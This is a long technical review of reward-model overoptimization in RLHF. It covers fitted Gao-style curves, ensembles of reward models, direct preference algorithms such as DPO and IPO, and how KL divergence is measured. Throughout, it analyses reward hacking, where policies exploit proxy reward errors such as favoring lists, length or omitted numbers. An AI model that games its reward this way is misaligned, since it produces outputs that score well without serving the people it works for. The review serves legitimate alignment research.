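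Gao and colleagues had made a prediction about retraining the reward model on new data. Suppose a developer divides a PPO run of total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

so retraining adds βd log k to the gold score. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.35, dividing a run that ends at the 41-nat peak into four stages would raise the score from 2.24 to about 5.3.

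An improvement that large is hard to believe. The PPO formula is too steep near the origin, and dividing a run into short stages uses that part of the curve repeatedly. The researchers warned that the prediction must fail for large k and left the problem for future work. The online Gemma results also indicate that new comparisons help, but they are win rates rather than gold scores at a known KL, so we can't use them to test the log k term.

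## What do reward-model ensembles change in the curve?

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines into one. Ensembles have usually raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, and in some experiments the decline disappeared. No study seems to have fitted α and β to an ensemble's curve, so it isn't clear whether the decline is gone or just starts after more optimization.

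### Three ways to combine scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules. If k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_k, the combined score R is one of these:

Mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

Worst case: R = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

Uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ · variance

The number λ sets how much disagreement between the models lowers a response's score. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules are conservative because a high score from one model can't outweigh low scores from the others.

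In this invented example, five models score three responses, and λ is 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.20 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Averaging the five models' scores ranks the response that one model overrates above the good one, while both conservative rules rank it below. None of the rules corrects the error that all five models share.

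The variance penalty also limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting errors in one model. If four models give 0 and the fifth gives x, the combined score is 0.2x − 0.08x². It rises until x reaches 1.25 and is negative once x passes 2.5. With the mean alone, the score is 0.2x, which keeps rising as x grows.

In the second row, the penalized score is lower than any of the five individual scores, which is hard to justify as an estimate of quality. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that avoids this:

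R = −t · log(average of e^(−r/t))

The result approaches the mean as t grows and the minimum as t shrinks. With t = 1, the overrated response scores 0.22. The uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2t) approximates this formula, and is exact if the uncertainty about the score is normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues suggest, on theoretical grounds, setting t equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty. For a penalty of 0.01, λ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used in their main comparisons. Nobody seems to have tested such a large λ.

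### Five reward models from one pretrained model

Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from five Pythia proxies trained on the same comparisons. The proxies differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They therefore started from the same pretrained weights and, in the noisy experiments, trained on the same flipped labels.

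For 44-million-parameter proxies under best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of labels flipped. The abstract gives a maximum of 70%, but this discrepancy matters less than the choice of zero point for the gold score, which changes all of these percentages. For example, an improvement from 1 to 1.3 is 30%, but adding one point to every score would make it 15%.

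The improvement looks more modest in win rates, which don't depend on the zero point. With noisy labels, the mean won about 58% of the time against a single proxy, practically the same as the two conservative rules, even though the gold score declined only under the mean. So by n = 12,500, the decline had hurt the mean very little relative to the other two.

The choice of rule mattered more under PPO. With 7-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on a single proxy only 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the worst-case rule and 59.0% for the uncertainty-weighted one. This seems to be because optimizing the mean led the policy towards responses that some proxies overrated. With noisy labels, the variance between the scores of 44-million-parameter proxies grew about 2.5-fold while PPO optimized their mean, but by only about 20% with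 a variance penalty.

Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced the decline under PPO but didn't remove it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which lowered the final score substantially. In one noisy-label experiment with the smaller penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable when training was extended to 10,000 steps. The researchers conclude that ensembles remove the need to stop training early. However, a policy can stop changing under a KL penalty, so more steps don't necessarily take it further from the reference policy.

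### A cheaper ensemble with OPT models

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, asked whether an ensemble needs several complete reward models. They gave one model three scoring layers, or heads, and used the lowest of the three scores. All the models came from OPT, an open family of language models. The policy and proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. The instructions came from the Alpaca dataset, with 25% label noise, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

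With PPO against a single proxy, gold scores rose and then fell, as in the original curve. The study used another model family and reports no coefficients, so it reproduces the curve only qualitatively. The gold model came from the same family as the proxies, which could hide part of the decline.

The three-headed model avoided much of the decline and reached gold scores similar to those of a full three-member ensemble, with less memory and training time. However, the full ensemble may have been at a disadvantage because it had only three members. Ahmed and colleagues said they chose three because earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gap between three and four members and little difference between four and five.

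The full ensemble's members needed at least three training passes over the comparisons to prevent overoptimization, while the three-headed model needed only one. An ensemble's success can therefore depend on how its members are trained as well as on how many there are.

Heads on a shared model can't differ much in their errors because they all use the same internal representation. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles made with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's layers, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. That fits the idea that ensemble members should differ in more than the final layer.

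### Does it help to vary pretraining?

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per size and task, so a five-member ensemble could combine models from one pretraining run or from five different runs. The 15 pretrained models are public.

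"Helping or Herding?" tested ensembles on summarizing Reddit posts, answering requests in dialogue, and writing news summaries that agree with their source. Its reward models were trained on human labels, unlike those of Coste and colleagues. It scored outputs mainly with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the proxy reward models.

They also had to deal with each reward model's arbitrary zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt. This offset doesn't affect how the mean ranks responses, but if one model scores them all ten points too low, its score will be the minimum every time. For the two tasks with preference comparisons, they therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

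These are the win rates over the starting policy under best-of-n, with ensembles using the mean:

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
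| Dialogue, n = 32 | 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Using different pretraining seeds helped in every comparison. On Reddit summaries, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model, and in dialogue it did slightly better. Taking the mean of the models' scores was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them. Taking the minimum was generally worse, except for a small advantage with the smallest models on Reddit summaries.

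Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how much error reward models share. They used one 3-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, then scored its choices with other models of the same size. The average score rose by 2.21 when scored by the model that made the choice, 1.96 by models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 by models from different runs. Scoring with models from the same pretraining run therefore showed only about half of the overstatement that scoring with models from different runs did. A Pythia ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed probably also leaves a good deal of overstatement undetected.

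In reinforcement learning, they trained a separate policy for each KL penalty. Weaker penalties let the policy move further, so each row below is a rough version of the overoptimization curve. The scores are the larger T5 judge's average rewards for Reddit summaries, again with ensembles using the mean:

| Reward model size | Reward from | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
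| 220M | Single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220M | Same pretraining | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220M | Different pretraining | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770M | Single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770M | Same pretraining | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770M | Different pretraining | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3B | Single model | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3B | Same pretraining | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3B | Different pretraining | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

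At the weakest penalty, every score fell sharply with the smallest models, while at 770 million parameters only the ensemble whose members had different pretraining was still improving. This is some of the best evidence that an ensemble can raise the peak and delay it, although runs with the same penalty don't necessarily reach the same KL.

### Errors that all the members share

Even the more varied ensembles left some failures untouched. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the text from trained policies with the human preference data:

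- In dialogue, about half of the answers from the ensemble-trained policy contained lists. In the preference data the figure was about 8%, for preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
- The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors easier to avoid.

Policies trained on the individual reward models mostly changed in the same ways, so combining their scores offered little protection.

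The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The lists fit this explanation particularly well because the human labels showed no preference for them.

Disagreement can't reveal such an error. Suppose each model's error is a shared part c plus an independent part u. With k models, the variance of the error in their mean is

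Var(c) + Var(u)/k.

Adding models shrinks only the second term, and their disagreement depends only on u. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores alone can identify the shared part. If all five models rate lists one point too high, their scores are the same as if lists were one point better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence about quality.

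### How far do the two studies disagree?

Two studies found that ensembles beat single models, though in both, gold or judge scores could still fall under reinforcement learning. These findings are more similar than the researchers' own descriptions suggest. Coste and colleagues write that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization under best-of-n, while Eisenstein and colleagues describe their own conclusions as more negative.

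The best-of-n results can't settle the disagreement, because Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 3.2 nats for summaries and 2.5 for dialogue. By 3.2 nats, a curve that follows the original formula has peaked only if β/α exceeds 0.28.

Eisenstein and colleagues probably optimized harder in reinforcement learning, training each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, compared with 3,000 in most of the Pythia runs. They point out that a policy partway through training may not have found the highest proxy score available at its KL. Some of the Pythia policies might therefore have been able to exploit the ensemble further at the same KL.

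The measured decline also depended on the judge. Win rates of policies trained with reinforcement learning declined more when the same policies were judged by PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen the preference data. The larger T5 judge, which had probably learned some of the proxies' errors, had made overoptimization look milder. Ensembles still beat single models when PaLM 2 was the judge, so their benefit was real.

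How much ensembles help also depends on the task. They helped only slightly with the news summaries, and varying pretraining added almost nothing. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that very short summaries were such an easy way to score well that every reward model favored them. Random label flips may instead lead each proxy to make somewhat different mistakes, so that combining the proxies removes more of the error. That could explain part of the large improvement in the noisy Pythia experiments.

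### Judges from different model families

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a more varied ensemble, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the average judgment of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was how likely these judges were to answer "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution; none of them was a trained reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy first improved and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Averaging judges from four model families didn't prevent overoptimization, but the experiment didn't test the conservative rules.

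Afrin and Shihab estimated how much independent information several judges provide. If the errors of k judges have equal variance and an average correlation ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their audits, four judges were worth only about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, and with the same correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for the accuracy of a combined reward. The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and random mistakes by that judge look like errors shared by all four.

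They also compared six ways of combining or choosing among five judges on 120 GSM8K problems, with 32 answers per problem from a small language model. No rule chose clearly better answers than the mean. The mean picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The five judges together were 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). This is a small test on one task, and best-of-32 reaches only 2.5 nats, where conservative rules have had little chance to help.

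### Higher α, lower β or a later peak?

A simple calculation shows how averaging could raise α. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, as in the example of regressional Goodhart, best-of-n with a large n raises the gold score by roughly

α = √2 · Var(quality) / √(Var(quality) + Var(noise))

per unit of d. If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, α is 1. Combining proxies divides the noise variance by the effective number of independent proxies. The table keeps β at an invented value of 0.2 and uses the best-of-n formula:

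| Reward from | α | KL at peak (nats) | Fall from peak by n = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy | 1.00 | 6.3 | 3% |
| Ensemble worth 1.5 independent proxies | 1.10 | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| Ensemble worth 5 independent proxies | 1.29 | 10.4 | None |

Even the weak ensemble, which leaves β unchanged, makes the decline too small to see. Cutting β to 0.17 while keeping α at 1 would also move the peak past the end of the Pythia experiment. The missing decline under best-of-n could therefore come from a change in either coefficient, and it doesn't rule out overoptimization with further optimization.

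β should also fall if the decline in gold score comes from unusual responses that one proxy overrates, because averaging would weaken the decline and a conservative rule would weaken it more. Errors shared by every proxy would remain, so β should stay above zero. This is consistent with the Pythia runs without a KL penalty, where gold scores still declined under the conservative rules.

Conservative rules might also lower α, because they penalize some good responses along with the bad ones. A single proxy that underrates a response can greatly lower its combined score. There is a hint of this trade-off in the noisy best-of-n results, where the mean and the conservative rules finished with almost the same win rates, but only the mean had declined. If their average gold scores were equally close, the mean must have been ahead at some smaller n.

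Nobody seems to have fitted the curves to check what ensembles change. Coste and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues, and Eisenstein and colleagues all report ensemble results without α or β. Aouad and colleagues appear to use only single proxy reward models.

The fit would need little new computation for best-of-n. The KL formula holds for any way of combining scores, so researchers could generate one pool of responses, score it with the gold model and every proxy, and use those scores to calculate the curves for all three rules and every ensemble size. The pool that Coste and colleagues already generated would be large enough for a first estimate.

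## Does the fitted form hold for direct preference algorithms?

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so developers have no proxy to enlarge or combine into an ensemble. The policies still overoptimize. The 2022 formula for PPO fits the resulting curves fairly well, but so does a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula. The published measurements are probably too noisy to distinguish between the two.

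### The reward model inside the policy

The best-known of these algorithms is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is the average reward minus a penalty of β' for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. Papers normally call this coefficient β, and the prime is added here to distinguish it from the fitted β in the overoptimization formulas. A smaller β' lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

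For any reward r, the policy that does best on this objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β') / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β' log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β' log Z(x).

Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, the one for which it would be the best possible policy. The Z term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which compares two responses to the same prompt. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, the difference is

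m = β' · (log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

DPO adjusts the policy's weights so that m predicts the labels, just as ordinary reward model training adjusts a difference in scores to predict them. This one round of training replaces both reward model training and reinforcement learning. In theory it leads to the same best policy as those two steps, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) points out.

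A small β' forces large changes in the policy. Suppose β' is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. Then m is only 0.14, and the implicit reward model gives the preferred response a 53% chance of winning. To reach 73%, training has to raise the ratio between the two probabilities about 22,000-fold. With β' = 0.5, a 7.4-fold increase is enough.

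### Three losses

DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) differ in how they penalize a given value of m:

| Algorithm | Loss | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^−m) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training starts at m = 0, where the policy and the reference policy are identical. DPO's loss keeps falling as m grows, so it always favors a larger gap between the two responses. SLiC stops increasing m once it reaches 1, and IPO reduces m if it exceeds its target. The original SLiC loss left out the reference policy. A later refinement added it, which made SLiC a close variant of DPO.

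### What replaces the proxy and gold scores?

The strict definition of overoptimization requires a proxy score, and substituting the policy's implicit reward adds no information beyond the KL divergence. Without the Z term, the average implicit reward over the policy's own responses is exactly β' times that divergence, so it rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference policy, whether or not the responses improve.

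Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for these algorithms. They instead look for a fall in quality as KL increases. In place of the gold score, they measure quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's summary of a Reddit post to the human-written one in the dataset.

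### The Pythia experiments

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries. For each size, they ran all three algorithms with seven values of β', for a total of 63 runs. Each run went through the data once, after supervised fine-tuning on the same task. They also measured win rates and KL at four intermediate checkpoints.

With all three algorithms, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Many runs with a small β' did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL kept growing. At 128 pairs per step, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. These policies therefore began to decline soon after warmup ended, although each run had too few checkpoints to locate the peak precisely.

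The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. For the same β', it reached a much higher KL than the larger models, and it showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. IPO kept KL lower than DPO or SLiC did for the same β', and its performance declined less. With the largest model, IPO showed little or no overoptimization. This fits its loss, the only one of the three that penalizes too large a margin.

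In an appendix, the researchers repeat the experiment for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They report the same trend, which suggests that it doesn't depend on Pythia or on summarization. They plot KL against win rate for this setting but don't fit a formula. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes humped curves as common among direct alignment algorithms.

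### How good is the fit?

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the PPO formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), with the win rate in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL and about the same as that of a quadratic in d.

The first comparison is mostly evidence for using d rather than KL. Plotted against KL, a quadratic in KL is nearly straight at first, while both 2022 formulas rise much more steeply and then bend. The result suggests that win rates also rise steeply at first, but it provides little evidence about whether the later decline involves a logarithm.

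The second comparison is a tie because the two formulas are nearly the same over a limited range. Close to any distance d₀, the logarithm is almost a straight line:

log d ≈ log d₀ − 1 + d/d₀

Substituting this into the PPO formula gives

R(d) ≈ d(α'' − (β/d₀) · d), where α'' = α + β − β log d₀.

This is the best-of-n formula with different coefficients. If d₀ is the distance at which the PPO curve peaks, then α'' equals 2β and the two curves peak at the same distance and height.

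The match holds over a fairly wide range. The table compares the PPO formula with the quadratic that stays closest to it between 0.5 and 1.5 times the peak distance, which is a ninefold range of KL. Both columns give the gain as a share of the PPO formula's peak gain.

| Distance relative to the peak | PPO formula | Closest quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 97% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 106% |
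| 1.25 | 97% | 101% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 83% |
| 2 (outside the fitted range) | 61% | 9% |

Within that range, the curves never differ by more than about 6% of the peak gain. If the best policy wins 20 percentage points more often than the reference policy, the largest difference is 1.2 points. Rafailov and colleagues used 256 prompts for each evaluation, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.1 points. Even if the wrong formula were off by the full 1.2 points everywhere, the typical gap between it and the measured win rates would rise only from 3.1 to 3.3 points. With one training run per setting, differences between seeds would add more noise.

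The formulas would be easier to tell apart with policies well past the peak. At twice the peak distance, the extrapolated curves in this example differ by about 10 percentage points. The tie suggests that the experiments included few such policies or that the true curve lies between the two.

The fit also assumes that d alone determines the win rate. The plots combine finished runs with a large β' and early checkpoints from runs with a small β', and two such policies may not have the same win rate even if they are equally far from the reference policy. In the 2022 PPO experiments, by contrast, a curve could come from a single run.

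Rafailov and colleagues plot their fitted curves but give no values for α, β or the errors. They also don't say whether the quadratics had a constant term, which would be a third coefficient. Their study therefore tests the formula's shape with open models, but not the values of its coefficients.

### Win rates are not rewards

Both 2022 formulas equal zero at d = 0, because Gao and colleagues measured gold scores relative to the reference policy. A win rate against human-written summaries doesn't start at zero, since the reference policy already wins some comparisons. Subtracting the reference policy's win rate before fitting could correct for this, but the paper does not mention doing so.

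The choice would matter a great deal for the coefficients. Suppose the reference policy wins 35% of comparisons and the win rate peaks at 60% when d = 5. These are the PPO coefficients that put the peak in the right place:

| Fitted quantity | α | β | Predicted win rate at d = 1 | Predicted win rate at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.31 | 0.12 | 31% | 37% |
| Gain over the reference policy | 0.13 | 0.05 | 48% | 50% |

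Fitting the raw win rate more than doubles both coefficients and makes the predicted fall after the peak much larger. Because the fitted curve starts at zero, it also implies that light optimization makes the policy worse than the reference policy.

Win rates also can't go below 0% or above 100%, but the formulas fall without limit. With raw win rates, the PPO formula becomes negative beyond 2.7 times the peak distance. At high win rates, the Bradley–Terry formula turns equal gains in reward into shrinking gains in win rate, so a reward curve that follows the PPO formula exactly would look flatter near its peak when plotted as a win rate.

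Converting each win rate w to its log-odds, log [w/(1 − w)], and subtracting the reference policy's value would remove most of these problems. The result has no upper or lower limit, starts at zero and, under the Bradley–Terry formula, is roughly a difference in reward. Nobody seems to have refitted the curves this way.

### A loss with many solutions

PPO can overoptimize because the policy writes unfamiliar responses and the proxy reward model scores some of them too high. A direct alignment algorithm never scores new responses during training, so the decline in its policy's quality needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the loss, which leaves the policy badly under-determined.

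Each comparison constrains only the difference between two responses. The experiment had 92,000 comparisons, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses. Many policies can therefore have the same loss, including some that put most of their probability on responses that never appear in the data.

An invented case with three responses shows how. With β' = 0.5, both of these policies have m = 1:

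| Response | Reference policy | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 40% | 70.5% | 8.8% |
| B (rejected) | 40% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| C (not in the data) | 20% | 20% | 90% |

DPO, IPO and SLiC each assign the two policies the same loss, because they use only the probabilities of A and B, and A has become 7.4 times as likely as B under both policies. If C is a bad response, however, the second policy is much worse. An explicit KL penalty would distinguish them, because the second policy's KL divergence is 1.18 nats, against 0.26 for the first.

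Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an artificial language small enough to list every response. Each response is a sequence of three actions, each chosen from three options, so there are 27 possible sequences. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of these, then gave it a single preference between two of the three. With all three algorithms, a large share of the probability moved to sequences that were not in the data. The sequences in the preference pair often became less likely, including the preferred one. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy, differing results, as expected when many policies fit the data equally well.

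A single preference pair is a deliberately extreme case of scarce data. A real language model uses the same weights for related responses, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar text. This may steer training towards sensible solutions, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

Preferred responses also become less likely in real models, and this isn't necessarily a bad sign. If the reference policy has learned to imitate the preferred responses, their average log [π / π_ref] is roughly minus the KL divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the new one, so it has to become negative as the policy changes. Win rates plotted against the square root of this decrease again rose and then fell, so some loss of probability accompanies improvement.

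The appendix adds a token-level explanation. It treats the policy's scores for possible next tokens as estimates of future reward, which depend in turn on estimates for continuations that are not in the data. With a small β', each estimate is close to the highest value among the possible continuations, so one overrated continuation can distort it. This would help explain why runs with a small β' decline most, though the researchers did not test it separately.

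### Would more varied data help?

If the problem is that the data cover too few responses, covering more should help. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Google DeepMind with T5 models. It compared two versions of IPO that start from the same labeled pairs. The offline version trains on those pairs directly. The online version first trains a proxy preference model on them, then repeatedly samples new pairs from the current policy and has the proxy label them.

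An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled the original pairs and judged the results on 2,048 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The policies and proxies had 770 million parameters. Win rates rose and then fell with both the online and offline versions on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The online version did better at the same KL and had a higher peak, even though the researchers tried many more settings for the offline version. They did not fit a formula, and they warn that their win rates are not directly comparable with the 2022 gold scores.

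To test coverage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, but training on the shuffled pairs generally brought little improvement over ordinary offline training, although it closed much of the gap with online training on the chat dataset. Offline training on better responses, with both responses in each pair taken from a finished online policy, barely improved on the reference policy.

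These results count against limited coverage as the whole explanation, but they are compatible with an under-determined loss, since even the saved pairs contain a tiny fraction of all possible responses. The advantage of online training is probably timing. If the policy starts to write response C too often, C soon appears in new pairs, and the proxy can give it a low score. In a shuffled dataset, the same pair may come up long before or after it is useful.

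*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a related explanation. For small changes to the policy, the loss behaves like a reward for a larger margin plus a penalty on the squared margin. If the pairs come from the current policy, this penalty acts like a KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, it restrains the policy only on the responses in that dataset, so it becomes less effective as the policy moves away from them.

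They illustrate this with a choice among four actions. When β' = 1, the best policy picks the highest-reward action 18% of the time, close to the reference policy's 10%, and the squared penalty changes the policy in much the same direction as a KL penalty would. When β' is very small, the best policy picks that action almost always. The two penalties then change the policy in different directions, which can be opposed, in which case the squared penalty increases KL.

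The proposed remedy weights each pair by the product of two ratios, one for each response. Each ratio is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference policy. A cap keeps a few pairs from dominating. As the policy moves away from the reference, the old responses become less likely and the pairs' weights shrink, so training gradually stops by itself.

The researchers tested this on Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the win rates. With β' = 0.01, DPO and most of its existing variants reached their best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version of DPO leveled off at d ≈ 5.5 (a KL divergence of about 30 nats) without declining. The researchers also drew curves through their results using the 2022 study's formula, but they did not report the coefficients in the main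 text. The ordinary DPO runs still confirm that win rate rises and then falls, with a newer model, a learned gold model and three seeds.

One existing variant, χPO, also avoided the decline at that setting. It comes from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), which bounds how errors in the implicit reward grow as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The bound depends on the chi-squared divergence (the average of π/π_ref under the new policy, minus one), which can be far larger than KL. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%, that response adds only about 0.09 nats to the KL but 100 to the chi-squared divergence. χPO therefore penalizes chi-squared divergence as well as KL, which discourages the policy from favoring responses that the reference policy would almost never write.

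Avoiding the decline doesn't guarantee a better policy. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Nguyen and colleagues measured GPT-4 win rates of 67.2% for χPO and 71.1% for ordinary DPO, with β' = 0.05. Theoretical work on the problem continues, for example in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026).

### Model size when the policy is also the reward model

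In the 2022 study, a larger proxy reward model lowered β and moved the peak to a higher KL, while a larger policy left the KL at the peak almost unchanged. In a direct alignment algorithm, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so their sizes can't vary separately. If the 2022 results carried over, a larger network should start to overoptimize at a higher KL because its implicit reward model is better.

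The Pythia results seem to fit this, since the 1-billion-parameter model declined first and the 6.9-billion-parameter model was the most robust. But the smallest model also reached a much higher KL for the same β', so it could have moved further along the same curve as the larger models instead of peaking earlier. Comparing the KL at each model's peak would distinguish these possibilities, but Rafailov and colleagues don't report those values.

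Tang and colleagues compared peaks for policies with 770 million and 3 billion parameters and found them at similar KL. For online training, this agrees with the 2022 result, because the proxy stayed the same while the policy grew. For offline training, it is more surprising, because the implicit reward model grew too. The two studies may differ because a fourfold increase in size is too small to show the effect, or because the smallest Pythia model was unusually weak. Tang and colleagues also caution that each size has its own reference policy, so KL values aren't quite comparable between sizes. The same caveat applies to the Pythia models.

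Larger networks seem to learn a better implicit reward in at least one respect, since theirs depends less on response length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone explained much more of the variation in log [π / π_ref] for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. It also explained more for policies that stayed close to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the reference policy.

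Length explains only part of the problem. With a length correction added to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, win rates still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse. The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was a poor warning sign, because among models of the same size it had no visible relationship with the win rate under any of the three algorithms. Tang and colleagues also found little correlation.

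## Do the results that rest on KL divergence carry over?

Open experiments only weakly support the original results about KL divergence, partly because studies measure it differently. Best-of-n studies generally use the same formula, which is accurate enough for long responses. PPO studies have to estimate KL from samples, and one of the estimates they use can be many times the true value. This makes it hard to check whether PPO really needs more KL than best-of-n, whether a KL penalty does more than stop training early, and how much a developer gains by retraining the reward model between rounds.

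### Measuring KL for best-of-n

The formula log n − (n−1)/n never underestimates the KL of best-of-n, but it can overestimate it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves this and shows that the error comes from repeated responses. If the reference policy often writes the same answer, extra samples often just repeat it, but the formula's value keeps rising with n.

If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. If the response with the highest proxy score has a 1% chance under the reference policy, the limit is log 100, or 4.6 nats, while the formula gives 8.4 at n = 12,500. The same paper finds that the formula clearly overestimates the KL at n ≈ 20 when a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answers questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

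The overestimate is at most 2n(n−1) times the chance that two samples are identical. At n = 12,500, it is below 0.1 nats if that chance is less than about one in three billion. Answers at least a paragraph long probably meet this condition, but one-word answers don't.

A few short-answer prompts would change the average KL only slightly. If a tenth of the prompts have a true KL of 3 nats at n = 12,500 and the formula is right for the rest, the average KL is 7.9 nats instead of 8.4, and d falls from 2.90 to 2.81. The correction also favors best-of-n, because it reaches the same gold score at a smaller distance.

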